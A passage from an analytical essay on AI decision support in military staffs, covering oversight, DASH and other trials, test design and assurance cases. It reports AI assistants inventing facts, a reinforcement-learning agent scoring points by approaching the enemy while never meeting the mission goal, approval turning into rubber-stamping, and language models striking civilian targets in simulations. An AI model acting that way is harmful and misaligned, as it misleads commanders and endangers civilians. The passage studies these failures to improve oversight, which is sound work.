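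The test would also cover a colonel who kept the scout's report from a general. This is a point in its favour, because people have decided in effect for their superiors for as long as there have been staffs. Software differs mainly in scale, since a filter with a bad rule can mislead every headquarters that uses it rather than one general.

### Putting the commander's intent in earlier

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue that a human's final approval comes far too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets. Asking a person to approve every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, so they would build the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weights that apply throughout an operation.

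They explain this with a model that resembles signal processing. A(*f*) stands for the software's behaviour, sorted by how often each part changes. Low frequencies are parts that rarely change, such as the aim of the operation, and high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. People set a weighting function, W(*f*), which strengthens or weakens each part. Applying W(*f*) to A(*f*) gives S(*f*), the system's actual behaviour.

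In the river example, "relieve the division by 08:00" would be a low-frequency element and keep its full weight. Switching roads when shelling starts would be a high-frequency reaction, and the commander could restrict it to roads the corps controls.

Annett and Giordano's proposal is closer to a metaphor than a method. They do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, they report no trial, and they use S(*f*) for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the caption of their diagram. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with *Losing the Loop*, which they had published the month before. There they warned that when human influence moves into the design of a system, authority spreads over designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who is responsible. Their proposal deliberately moves human influence into the design. They would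 extend responsibility to cover the design as well, which is reasonable in principle, but a commander who receives a weighting function from a contractor may not understand what it does.

The idea suits a prompting assistant better than an autonomous system. Given the instruction "Relieve the division by 08:00", the assistant would ask about anything that threatens that time, including artillery on the southern road. If the commander forgot to mention something, the assistant might fail to ask a question, which is usually less harmful than issuing a wrong order.

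### Showing what the system left out

Designers can also let people see what the software filtered out. An assistant could display a line such as "941 reports today produced no prompt", with a link to the list of reports and the rule that filtered them out. Planners could then check the selection, though few will read all 941 reports.

Checking a random sample can suggest over time that the assistant misses important reports, but it is unlikely to catch a particular one in time to act on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports a day, the assistant failed to prompt the planner about one important report. An officer who read 50 of the 941 at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it before that night's crossing. Over a month, the same officer would read 1,500 reports and find one or two important ones.

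Sorting the hidden reports by the decision the planner faces would be more useful. If the planner is about to switch to the southern bridge, the assistant could show that 14 unprompted reports mention the southern road. The planner can skim those in a few minutes, and the scout's report would be among them.

### Minimum review times

A rule could require a reviewer to spend at least ten minutes on each target or order. Reviewing 2,000 targets would then take 333 hours of work, which four reviewers on duty around the clock could finish within 96 hours. Four is a small number for a large air campaign, so a high tempo does not by itself rule out careful review.

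War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* is more pessimistic, arguing that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. It recommends that they redesign oversight instead of abandoning it, and that allied governments agree now on which judgments remain human and use the same technology to improve oversight. The first claim is convincing for targets that appear and vanish within minutes, but less so for a list that a staff compiles over days, where more reviewers would solve much of the problem.

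A minimum review time does not ensure that reviewers think, because they can wait ten minutes and then click. Still, the experiment on meal choices described earlier did find less overreliance when people had to wait for a suggestion. More time would not have helped a reviewer at Minab who saw only the outdated record. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, which could apply often because many situations in a war look like emergencies. It would probably work best with a limit on how many items one reviewer may handle in a shift, so that the headquarters has to add people or slow down when the queue grows.

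### Who checks when the staff shrinks

All of these remedies need people, and some officers hope that AI will let them manage with fewer. The War on the Rocks article *The Machine Staff* gives good reasons for smaller headquarters. Smaller headquarters need less equipment and emit fewer radio signals, which makes them harder for the enemy to find and easier to disperse and move. Ukraine's experience with drones and long-range fire has already led US Army planners to redesign command posts along these lines.

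The article would make the deepest cuts among staff who produce information, such as those who collect data and assemble briefings, and the smallest among those with the experience to challenge it. An officer's job would shift from building an analysis to questioning one. This is difficult because a person who reviews a polished recommendation has not worked through the problem and may not notice a weak assumption.

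The remaining officers would also have more work. In the earlier example, checking a day's 59 prompts took 5.9 hours, which is about an hour each for six officers but about three hours each for two, on top of their other duties. Annett and Giordano add that a new tool needs so much checking at first that it may save little time, and that a force in a hurry will be tempted to skip the checks. A headquarters that cuts posts because it expects to save time would lose the people it needs to find out whether the tool really saves any.

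*The Machine Staff* also warns that a staff that stops practising planning without machines may be unable to plan when the network fails. An enemy could also deceive a staff that defers to its software, without touching the software, by setting out decoys and sending false signals to its sensors. According to the article, Chinese procurement documents describe decision support systems partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the officer corps, which would make Chinese headquarters good targets for this kind of deception.

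Many experienced officers learned to spot a bad estimate by writing estimates as juniors. If software takes over that work, an army could keep the officers who are best at spotting errors for ten years and then find that it has trained no successors. It could avoid this by having junior officers write some estimates themselves and compare them with the software's, though this would use up part of the time the software saves.

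The article proposes that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for different staff designs. This is sensible because nobody yet knows how small a staff can get before it stops catching errors. The tests would have to include days with bad data and broken networks, since a small staff will look best when everything works.

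## What trials with military staffs have found

The best-known trials of AI with military personnel measure how fast software can produce plans, and provide much less evidence about whether it helps people notice something they have missed. The US Air Force ran the most widely quoted ones, the DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In each sprint, programmers spend two weeks writing software for one task while battle managers try it out in a simulated fight. The tasks are tactical and take minutes, but commentators use the results to argue about AI in much larger headquarters.

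### The DASH sprints

The Air Force held three sprints in 2025, all in Las Vegas.

| Sprint | Task | People without the software | Results with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Work out which actions are possible against an object on the map | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
| DASH-2, July | Choose a weapon for a known target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options, similar error rate |
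| DASH-3, September | Plan operations that combine air, sea, space and cyber forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

In the first sprint, four companies and an Air Force team wrote software to work out what the force could do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it, and which of these actions were permissible. American and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The results in the table come from the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The battle managers fought the unaided battle first and had also helped the programmers improve the software, so some of the sevenfold gain in speed may be due to practice. The account does not give the number of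 battle managers, so it is hard to tell how much chance contributed.

In the second sprint, six companies and an Air Force team wrote programs that read each incoming task and displayed a ranked list of available weapons, often with reasons. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The figures of 8 seconds and 16 minutes come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who took part and is unconnected to the AI model of the same name. He told The War Zone that the software generated 10 courses of action while the human team generated three (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

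Other figures from the same sprint do not match his. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the gain in speed at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He also claimed a thirty-fold increase in the number of solutions, but going from 3 to 10 is about a threefold increase. The two officers may have been describing different runs or different tools. The software was much faster by both officers' figures, but the figures differ too much for any one of them to be quoted as the size of the effect.

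Two of the companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At five seconds per solution, a battle manager would need 25 minutes to read all 300, which is longer than it takes to solve the problem by hand. In practice people will look at the top of the list, so the software's ranking matters far more than the number of options. The software in DASH-2 ranked the weapons by overall suitability, so the trial tested its recommendations.

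Ohlund said that the recommendations had error rates similar to people's, and that one company's program had a validity of about 70 percent, which a single fix to its algorithm would have raised above 90. Claude was more critical of the plans, saying that "they weren't necessarily completely viable". He described, for example, software that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the weapon might miss.

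If a person had made that mistake, an assistant could usefully prompt them: "The forecast gives cloud over the target. The weapon has an infrared sensor. Have you considered this?" But it could display this prompt only if its designers had connected the forecast with the weapon's limits, and the software in Claude's example evidently lacked that connection. DefenseScoop also reports that some tools failed to recognise particular messages. A prompting assistant with the same fault would display no prompt when it received such a message.

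The sprint did produce one encouraging sign for the assistive role. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager, said that when he needed to investigate something he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued the software for suggesting options he would not have thought of. This is one person's impression, and an exercise that included satellites might have had the same effect without any software. Still, the software could have reminded him that a satellite was available without ranking any options.

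### Ninety-seven percent against 48

In the DASH-3 experiment, AI plans were reportedly viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for plans made by people. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

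A viable plan was roughly one that could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. The Air Force judged the plans itself, but neither Breaking Defense nor the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, names the judges or explains how they scored the plans. It would help to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from software, since neat formatting might have impressed them, and whether they rejected plans for any error or only for errors that would make the plan fail.

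The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent covers all the people's plans. Picking the best of several tools makes the software look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, luck alone would raise the best tool's score to about 93 percent on average. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the average tool's score, which neither account gives, would be more useful to a headquarters.

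The winning company had also prepared its data unusually well. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that this company had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its software could use. The result therefore depends heavily on work that one company did before timing began. If such preparation took six hours and the software then saved 18 minutes per plan, a headquarters would need to produce 20 plans to recover that time. The preparation might be worthwhile for weapon data that rarely change, but less so for hundreds of new reports a day.

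The people in DASH-3 worked at a disadvantage. Ohlund said that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training, put them under pressure and gave them an hour. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew. DASH-3 therefore does not show that half of an experienced crew's plans for a familiar mission would be unworkable.

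The difficulties people had with the briefing strengthen the case for prompts. According to Ohlund, many were overwhelmed by it and forgot or misremembered parts of it when they had to plan, whereas "the computer does not forget". Software could compare every figure in a briefing with a person's draft and ask about any that conflict. The sprint did not test this use, so nobody knows how much of the gap such questions would have closed.

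Claude's account and the 97 percent are consistent because they come from different sprints, with different tasks and measures. Claude described the July sprint, in which the software was two weeks old and made errors about as often as people did. Ohlund's figure is for the best tool in the autumn sprint, which set a new task, and that tool's makers had prepared the data. The accounts are easy to confuse because officials used the phrase "courses of action" in both sprints. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) gives figures from both side by side and reports that nobody observed hallucinations "during the experiments", although Ohlund made that remark about DASH-3.

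DASH-3 also does not show that anyone fixed the problem with cloud. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing an airfield closure or a delay. A plan could avoid the closed airfield and still use an infrared weapon in cloud. The absence of observed hallucinations does not show that the problem was fixed either, because a plan can overlook the weather without inventing anything.

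Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people something to build on. Her remark is compatible with the 97 percent, because a viable plan can still need a lot of work. The headlines' comparison between software and people does not show how good the plans were after people had worked on them. That result would have been more useful for evaluating an assistant. Ohlund regards none of the six companies' tools as ready for operational staffs. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

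A later sprint, with a Space Force member in charge of the crew, again compared runs with and without companies' software. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the data supported the operators' favourable conclusions, but gives no figures. The official accounts of the series also leave out how often operators accepted a bad suggestion. The Air Force may well have this figure, because its researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

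### A brigade staff at Fort Polk

A trial closer to ordinary staff work took place during a US Army training rotation in Louisiana, where the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used several AI tools to produce three complete operations orders, each in about 23 hours. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the work for the Modern War Institute.

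In one example, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defence for 20 minutes while intelligence and fire-support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded them, and within 30 minutes another AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. Other tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade issue a first warning to its battalions within an hour. The planner, the operations officer and the commander developed courses of action by hand, without AI.

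The orders met the Army's rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. At 23 hours per order, the staff would have had at least 69 hours between receiving a mission and carrying it out. The captains write that they worked much faster than most brigade staffs in such a rotation, but they give no figures for other brigades. No second staff planned the same missions without AI, and a well-trained brigade might have been fast without it.

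The executive officer, who runs the staff, also had an AI tool write pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. He took them to a meeting where the staff sections coordinate their work. This is the closest any of these trials came to prompting. The questions had no single right answer, did not propose another plan and left the staff to work out what to change.

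It differed from the assistant in the river example in two ways. The questions did not refer to a particular report that somebody had missed, and a senior officer had to ask for them. He presumably also dropped the poor ones, which would have spared the staff some false alarms. The captains believe the questions made the planning more rigorous, but they do not say which questions changed an order or how many the staff had already considered. Their account supports the idea that a working staff can fit such questions into its routine, but it doesn't show that the plans improved.

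The tools also made errors that could kill people if a unit acted on them. The captains list wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these because they checked everything, but the list cannot include errors that nobody caught. The tools also ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, which an enemy would try to disrupt.

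The transcript could help a prompting assistant more than the captains' article suggests, because it records what the planners have discussed. If the intelligence officer mentions a minefield during the 20-minute talk, the transcript shows that everyone at the map has heard about it. The assistant could then prompt the planners about a report that nobody mentioned. Recording every discussion would also cause problems; for example, officers might speak less freely.

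### Student planners in the Marine Corps

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College has produced the evidence closest to the operational level. Its students, officers from several services, practise planning joint campaigns in teams that combine intelligence, operations, logistics and other specialities. During the 2024–25 academic year, a few of them had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Joseph Chapa, who taught at the college, and Sofia Cantu, who had studied there, draw lessons from surveys of the students and from the supplier's usage data.

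The students used the model most in mission analysis, early in the process, when a team is still collecting ideas and facts. Fewer used it later, but those who did rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students may have become better at using it. Another possible explanation is that students who got poor answers stopped using it, which would raise the average rating even if nobody improved.

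Planners turned to the model mainly when they were working outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it for planning logistics or information operations than for planning fires. In the last and largest exercise, where more students worked in their own speciality, participants felt little need to consult the model and often found its answers redundant, and many asked each other instead.

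Asking a colleague is sensible, and an artillery expert may be right that a chatbot has little to teach them, but they can still have missed this morning's report about an ammunition train. A model that waits for questions will not alert them to it. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which teams must compare their own analysis with the model's, including when they compare courses of action and assess risk. These checkpoints would reach the confident expert, but a prompt about the ammunition train would too, and it would take less of everyone's time.

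The college did not compare the plans of teams with and without the model, and the article does not give the number of students involved. People could consult the tool it tested, but the tool did not prompt them or consistently make recommendations. The lessons are useful for deciding when an assistant should offer input unasked, but they do not show whether it improves campaign plans.

### Two small experiments

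CAE, which makes military simulators, ran a more carefully controlled experiment with Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a sensitive site in a simulation (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*). They could send a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed team or an emergency vehicle to deal with intruders, accidents and false alarms. A language-model assistant recommended the next step and answered typed questions.

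Each participant worked through an easy session with 5 threats and a hard session with 14, once with the assistant and once without it. In the hard sessions, participants investigated 84 percent of the threats on their own but only 67 percent with the assistant, a statistically significant difference of about two threats per session. They fully resolved about the same share either way, 42 and 41 percent, and they were no faster with the assistant. The researchers varied the order of the sessions, so practice is a less likely explanation for these results than it was in the first DASH sprint.

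Eye tracking suggests why. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and they looked at the simulation for about a quarter less time than they did without the assistant. They asked it very few questions. Most of its advice seemed credible to the researchers, but it appeared as dense text in a separate window, and participants had to read it while new threats appeared in the simulation.

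The assistant also made things up. It told one participant that the site's main entrance was on the north side, where there was water, and told another that more armed teams were available when there was only one. The second error would be especially dangerous in a headquarters, where a planner might ask for reserves hoping the answer is yes.

CAE built the assistant and employs most of the researchers, so they had little incentive to produce an unflattering result. But a short and fairly simple exercise with ten civilians cannot show how a trained staff would perform over several days. The experiment tested recommending, and its main lesson for prompting is that any text on the screen, even good advice, takes attention from something else. Price and colleagues suggest that a future version could use eye tracking to prioritize events the user is not looking at, which would make it much closer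 to a prompting assistant.

The Brazilian Air Force has tested software that answers questions from a technical manual. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four trained image analysts ten multiple-choice questions on radio waves and antennas, subjects they need to understand to identify radars in photographs. The analysts could consult the manual. The software took the same test on a laptop without an internet connection, using small language models that a unit could run in the field.

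Three analysts got all ten questions right and the fourth got eight. The best version of the software also got eight, so the claim that it matched the human score holds only for the lowest-scoring analyst. It finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When it also had to justify its answers so that a person could check them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. One of the smaller models also got fewer answers right when it had to justify them.

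The analysts never used the software, so this study compares them with it but does not test assistance. Dantas and colleagues call it a pilot and plan to have the analysts write a reconnaissance report with the software's help. The analysts have already rated the mental demand of writing the report without it at 6 out of 7. An assistant could reduce that demand considerably, though the experience at CAE suggests that it could also add to the work.

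### Software that examines a person's plan

None of these trials compared staffs that had software criticise their plans with staffs that did not. The Navy's TADMUS test in the 1990s came closer, using a display that listed the evidence against an officer's assessment. One newer prototype, for small Army units, could eventually support such a comparison.

In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) describes a system he is developing at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. The system takes a mission from the map software that troops already use and runs it in a combat simulation. In simulation mode, it plays back the leader's own plan, which is meant to show how long the movement will take, where the two sides will start shooting, and how many casualties to expect. In the other mode, it searches for a better plan and recommends it.

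The recommending mode has not worked yet. Corbett used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn points. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a model of a training village in California. He trained five versions, each in under four hours on a computer that cost about $5,000. None succeeded, and in four of the five the squad killed nobody.

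Corbett thinks the program probably settled too early on a mediocre approach. The scoring may have encouraged this. One version averaged 8.2 points per attempt without any kills. The only other way to earn points from the mission was to move closer to the enemy, so the squad had apparently learned to collect points for approaching. Judged by the score alone, the training would have seemed to be going well, which shows how hard it is to write down what a commander wants. Corbett now plans to start from the leader's own plan and have the software improve it.

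The simulation mode has been more successful. It reproduced a squad's route and moved the squad along it. Replaying a plan is a mild form of criticism because it can show a leader a problem, such as the squad arriving after dark, without saying how to fix it. The replay is currently too crude to rely on heavily. The simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, so a sensible plan that depends on any of these could look bad.

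No leader has yet used the system in a study. Corbett plans to run an in-person study to measure how much time and mental effort the system saves. It would also be useful to record whether leaders change their plans after watching the replay, and whether they were right to do so.

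## What a test of a prompting assistant has to show

A test of a prompting assistant has to show whether a headquarters' staff will overlook less with the software than without it. Measuring the software's accuracy is not enough, because staff may not act on good prompts. Suppose one assistant prompts planners about 90 percent of the important reports they have missed, but adds so many pointless prompts that they act on only half of the good ones. The planners then catch 45 percent of the reports they had missed. A second assistant prompts them about only 70 percent of the missed reports, but they act on 90 percent of its good prompts and so catch 63 percent. A test of the software alone would still rank the first assistant higher, because it finds more of the missed reports.

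A test should therefore cover the operator and the system together. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, argues in a briefing on human-machine teams that evaluators must measure the team as well as the human and the machine. Singh (2025) gives an example from the search for improvised bombs, in which changing only how the human fitted into the process changed the results significantly, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. At least one of the arrangements used a formula for the operator's trust, so the result illustrates the problem better than it predicts what soldiers would do.

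The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature", so testers have few established measures to draw on. The general standard for operational testing is clearer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says such tests measure whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the environment where they will use it. For the bridge assistant, this means testing it with staff officers who have a full inbox and a deadline.

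### What to measure

The first measure is the share of planted facts that the staff accounts for before the order goes out. Researchers put these facts, such as the bridge's new weight limit, into the incoming reports. A planner who has read the report and keeps the northern bridge in the plan for a good reason still counts as having accounted for the limit.

The second is the share of sound plans that the staff wrongly changes. If an assistant made planners worry about every bridge, they would catch many omissions but also send brigades on needless three-hour detours.

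A test of appropriate reliance needs to report both the share of correct prompts that planners act on and the share of false prompts that they reject. Combining them into one score hides uncritical acceptance. If nine prompts in ten are correct, a planner who acts on all of them scores 90 percent without thinking about any.

The time measured should run from the first report to the finished order, including the minutes spent checking prompts. The DASH trials recorded impressive gains in speed, but a prompting assistant may well slow a staff down and still be worth having. Researchers commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

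The last measure is how well the staff performs without the assistant. After some weeks of use, the researchers would disconnect it without warning and compare the staff's performance with that of a staff that never had it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

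### A trial on the river crossing

A trial could randomly assign planners to three groups. All would receive the same order, the same few hundred reports, the same draft plan and the same amount of time. The first group would work unaided. The second would receive prompts such as the one about the engineers' 16:00 report. The third would receive a recommendation, such as "Move the brigade over the southern bridge". The software should detect the same problems for the second and third groups, so that only the form of its output differs.

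The trial needs four kinds of case, because software can be right or wrong both when it displays something and when it does not.

| | The draft plan overlooks something important | The draft plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The software displays a prompt or recommendation | Do planners use good advice? | Do planners resist bad advice? |
| The software displays nothing | Do planners still look for themselves? | How often do planners spoil a good plan unprompted? |

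The false prompts in the top right cell have to be believable. For example, a prompt could be a question about the cracked pier when a later report states that engineers have repaired it. The planner will find that report if they check, but will order the detour if they defer to the prompt. In the same situation, the software in the recommendation arm would recommend the southern bridge. Some cases should also have a best answer that the software never recommends, such as sending only the tanks south, because the recommendations would look better than they are if the southern bridge were always right.

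The share of false prompts affects how far planners trust the assistant, so the trial should use the share that the headquarters expects in practice. That could be several false prompts for every useful one.

Giving every planner the same draft plan ensures that it contains the omission, but people may defend a plan less stubbornly if they did not write it. Planners could instead write their own plans, but then the test depends on enough of them missing the report. A small pilot could test whether the choice makes much difference.

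Plans are hard to score consistently. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified planners graded the same 190 points in written plans analysing a mission. Each point had a written pass condition, yet the planners split two against two on 26 of them. The judges in the bridge trial should use criteria that the researchers set beforehand, and should not know which arm a plan came from. A criterion such as "mentions the 50-tonne limit or sends no vehicle above it over the bridge" is much easier to apply than "shows awareness of the bridge's condition".

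### How many cases the trial needs

If unaided planners catch 50 percent of the planted omissions and prompted planners catch 70 percent, a small trial could easily miss the difference. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that exists (the power). These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases in each arm:

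n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 0.6 is the average of the two catch rates, and 0.4 is the average share missed. Three arms therefore need 279 cases with a planted omission. By the same formula, the sound plans need a separate sample of about 140 cases per arm to distinguish a 5 percent rate of wrong changes by planners from a 15 percent rate. This brings the trial to roughly 700 cases.

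Comparing prompts with recommendations could take far more cases than comparing prompts with no help. If planners given prompts caught 70 percent of omissions and planners given recommendations caught 75 percent, the trial would need about 1,250 cases per arm to detect the difference. A trial of realistic size can probably show whether prompts beat no help, but it may not show whether they beat recommendations at catching omissions. It could still detect larger differences in how often planners follow bad advice.

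#### Ten cases from one crew

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Ten cases from one crew are not independent. If one member is an engineer who always checks bridge limits, the crew will catch nearly every planted bridge, and the other members will start checking too after the first one.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of independent cases needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per crew. The term ρ (rho) measures how alike results within a crew are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different crews) to 1 (identical). With ten cases per crew and an invented ρ of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so a hundred cases from ten crews are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. To match 93 independent cases, each arm would need 344 cases, or 35 crews.

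An army is unlikely to lend 105 crews to a software trial. Researchers could compare each crew with itself by having it work in all three arms on different cases, but a crew that has just received a prompt about a bridge will probably check the next bridge without one. Varying the order of the arms and the kind of omission would reduce this problem. Alternatively, researchers could test individual planners, whom a staff college could supply much more easily, and then run a few full staffs to see whether they behave very differently.

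The cases also have to vary. If 93 planners all face the same cracked pier, the trial shows how well people handle that pier but gives little evidence about how they would handle fuel shortages or blocked ports.

### From test results to a decision to field

If prompted planners catch 70 percent of the omissions in the trial, the headquarters still has to decide whether that result will hold for its own planners next year. Engineers organise this reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. For the bridge assistant, the claim might be that planners in this headquarters will catch at least 60 percent of important omissions. The trial is the evidence, and the argument is that its officers, reports and software were similar enough to the headquarters' own. If the supplier then replaces the language model,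 the claim and the evidence stay the same, but the argument no longer holds because the trial used different software.

Richard and colleagues think AI agents cause the most trouble in this third part. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices, they worked out eight assumptions that testers make about a system. Agents weaken all eight.

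| What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | The agent combines its tools in ways that nobody listed |
| They know what inputs it will receive | The agent chooses which sources to search |
| It stays connected to the same systems and tools | New connections appear after testing |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Each step builds on the last, so small differences grow |
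| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's stored memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| Its objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text, and sound parts can contradict each other |
| An operator can understand it and step in | Opacity, speed and volume leave the operator less able to do so |

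In one of their examples, an agent proposes two changes: transferring a maintenance unit between support areas, and reassigning the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would treat both as "reassign a unit" and might check only the first, even though the second would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims, such as the claim that an agent is safe for command and control. They derive ten narrower claims that testers might still support if the methods mature. One is that the agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. For the bridge assistant, the role might be to ask about reports that contradict a written assumption, and the conditions might be that it works in English and uses six named databases. Makers of self-driving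 cars already limit their claims by weather, speed and type of road. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that war is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy tries to create conditions that the testers left out.

Another claim is that testers can recognise a bad path even when the final answer looks acceptable. An assistant that displays the right question about the northern bridge after reading a report on a different bridge is right by luck, and a test that looked only at the question would count it as a success. A further claim is that ordinary code checks dangerous actions before they happen, for instance by blocking the assistant from sending an order. Testers can also measure how much the system varies from run to run. If the assistant asks about the pier in 14 of 20 runs on identical reports, one successful demonstration is very weak evidence that it will ask reliably.

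Richard and colleagues carefully describe what could go wrong, but they inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and testing methods, not from their own tests. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the remedies in the analysis come from preprints and have not been tested under military conditions.

A prompting assistant can also avoid several of the problems by design. It can search a fixed list of databases, pursue one fixed task and work without other agents. Memory is harder to avoid, because the assistant needs to record what the planner has seen so that it can estimate what they have considered. A designer could store that record in an ordinary database, separate from the language model, so that testers can inspect and reset it between runs.

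#### Approval as a rubber stamp

Richard and colleagues did not assess the eighth assumption, that an operator can supervise the system. One reason is that supervision depends on both the operator and the system, and testing it would take experiments on people, which fall outside the practices they reviewed. The other is that testers need to know how reliably the system behaves before they can judge whether an operator trusts it too much or too little. Richard and colleagues call this the largest gap. Until someone fills it, they argue, commitments to human oversight rest on an operator being present rather than on evidence that the operator oversees the system.

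They illustrate the difficulty with a system that continuously proposes new tasks for units while an officer approves or rejects each one. The system's output determines how much the officer has to review, so the officer has the least time for each proposal when the fighting is most intense. Approval rates rise as the system improves, but also as approving becomes a habit, so an officer who approves 98 of 100 proposals might be working with an excellent system or might have stopped reading them.

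Richard and colleagues recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons for them. This helps, but an officer can also reject proposals carelessly. Planted errors would better show whether a high approval rate reflects good proposals or careless approval. If the researchers slip ten bad proposals into an exercise and the officer rejects nine, the high approval rate is a good sign, but if the officer approves nine, the system is in effect making the decisions. The bridge trial uses false prompts for the same purpose, since a planner can get a perfect response rate by clicking "considered" on everything.

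### What benchmarks of language models can show

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often test the language model alone on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Military benchmarks differ in what they measure. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and scored their accuracy and refusals. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises other evaluations for relying mostly on tactical success, which can reward a model for enemy casualties or captured ground without accounting for legal limits.

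In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined how models choose targets. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose actions from a list of 30. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, all now old. Gemini struck at least one purely civilian target in 17 percent of its simulations and LLaMA in 67 percent. Expected civilian harm per strike also rose as the crises went on.

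Six countries with three actions per turn make up to 252 choices in a simulation. LLaMA averaged about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, or 1.4 percent of that maximum, though even one deliberate strike on a hospital is too many. However, half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison and no baseline for acceptable behaviour.

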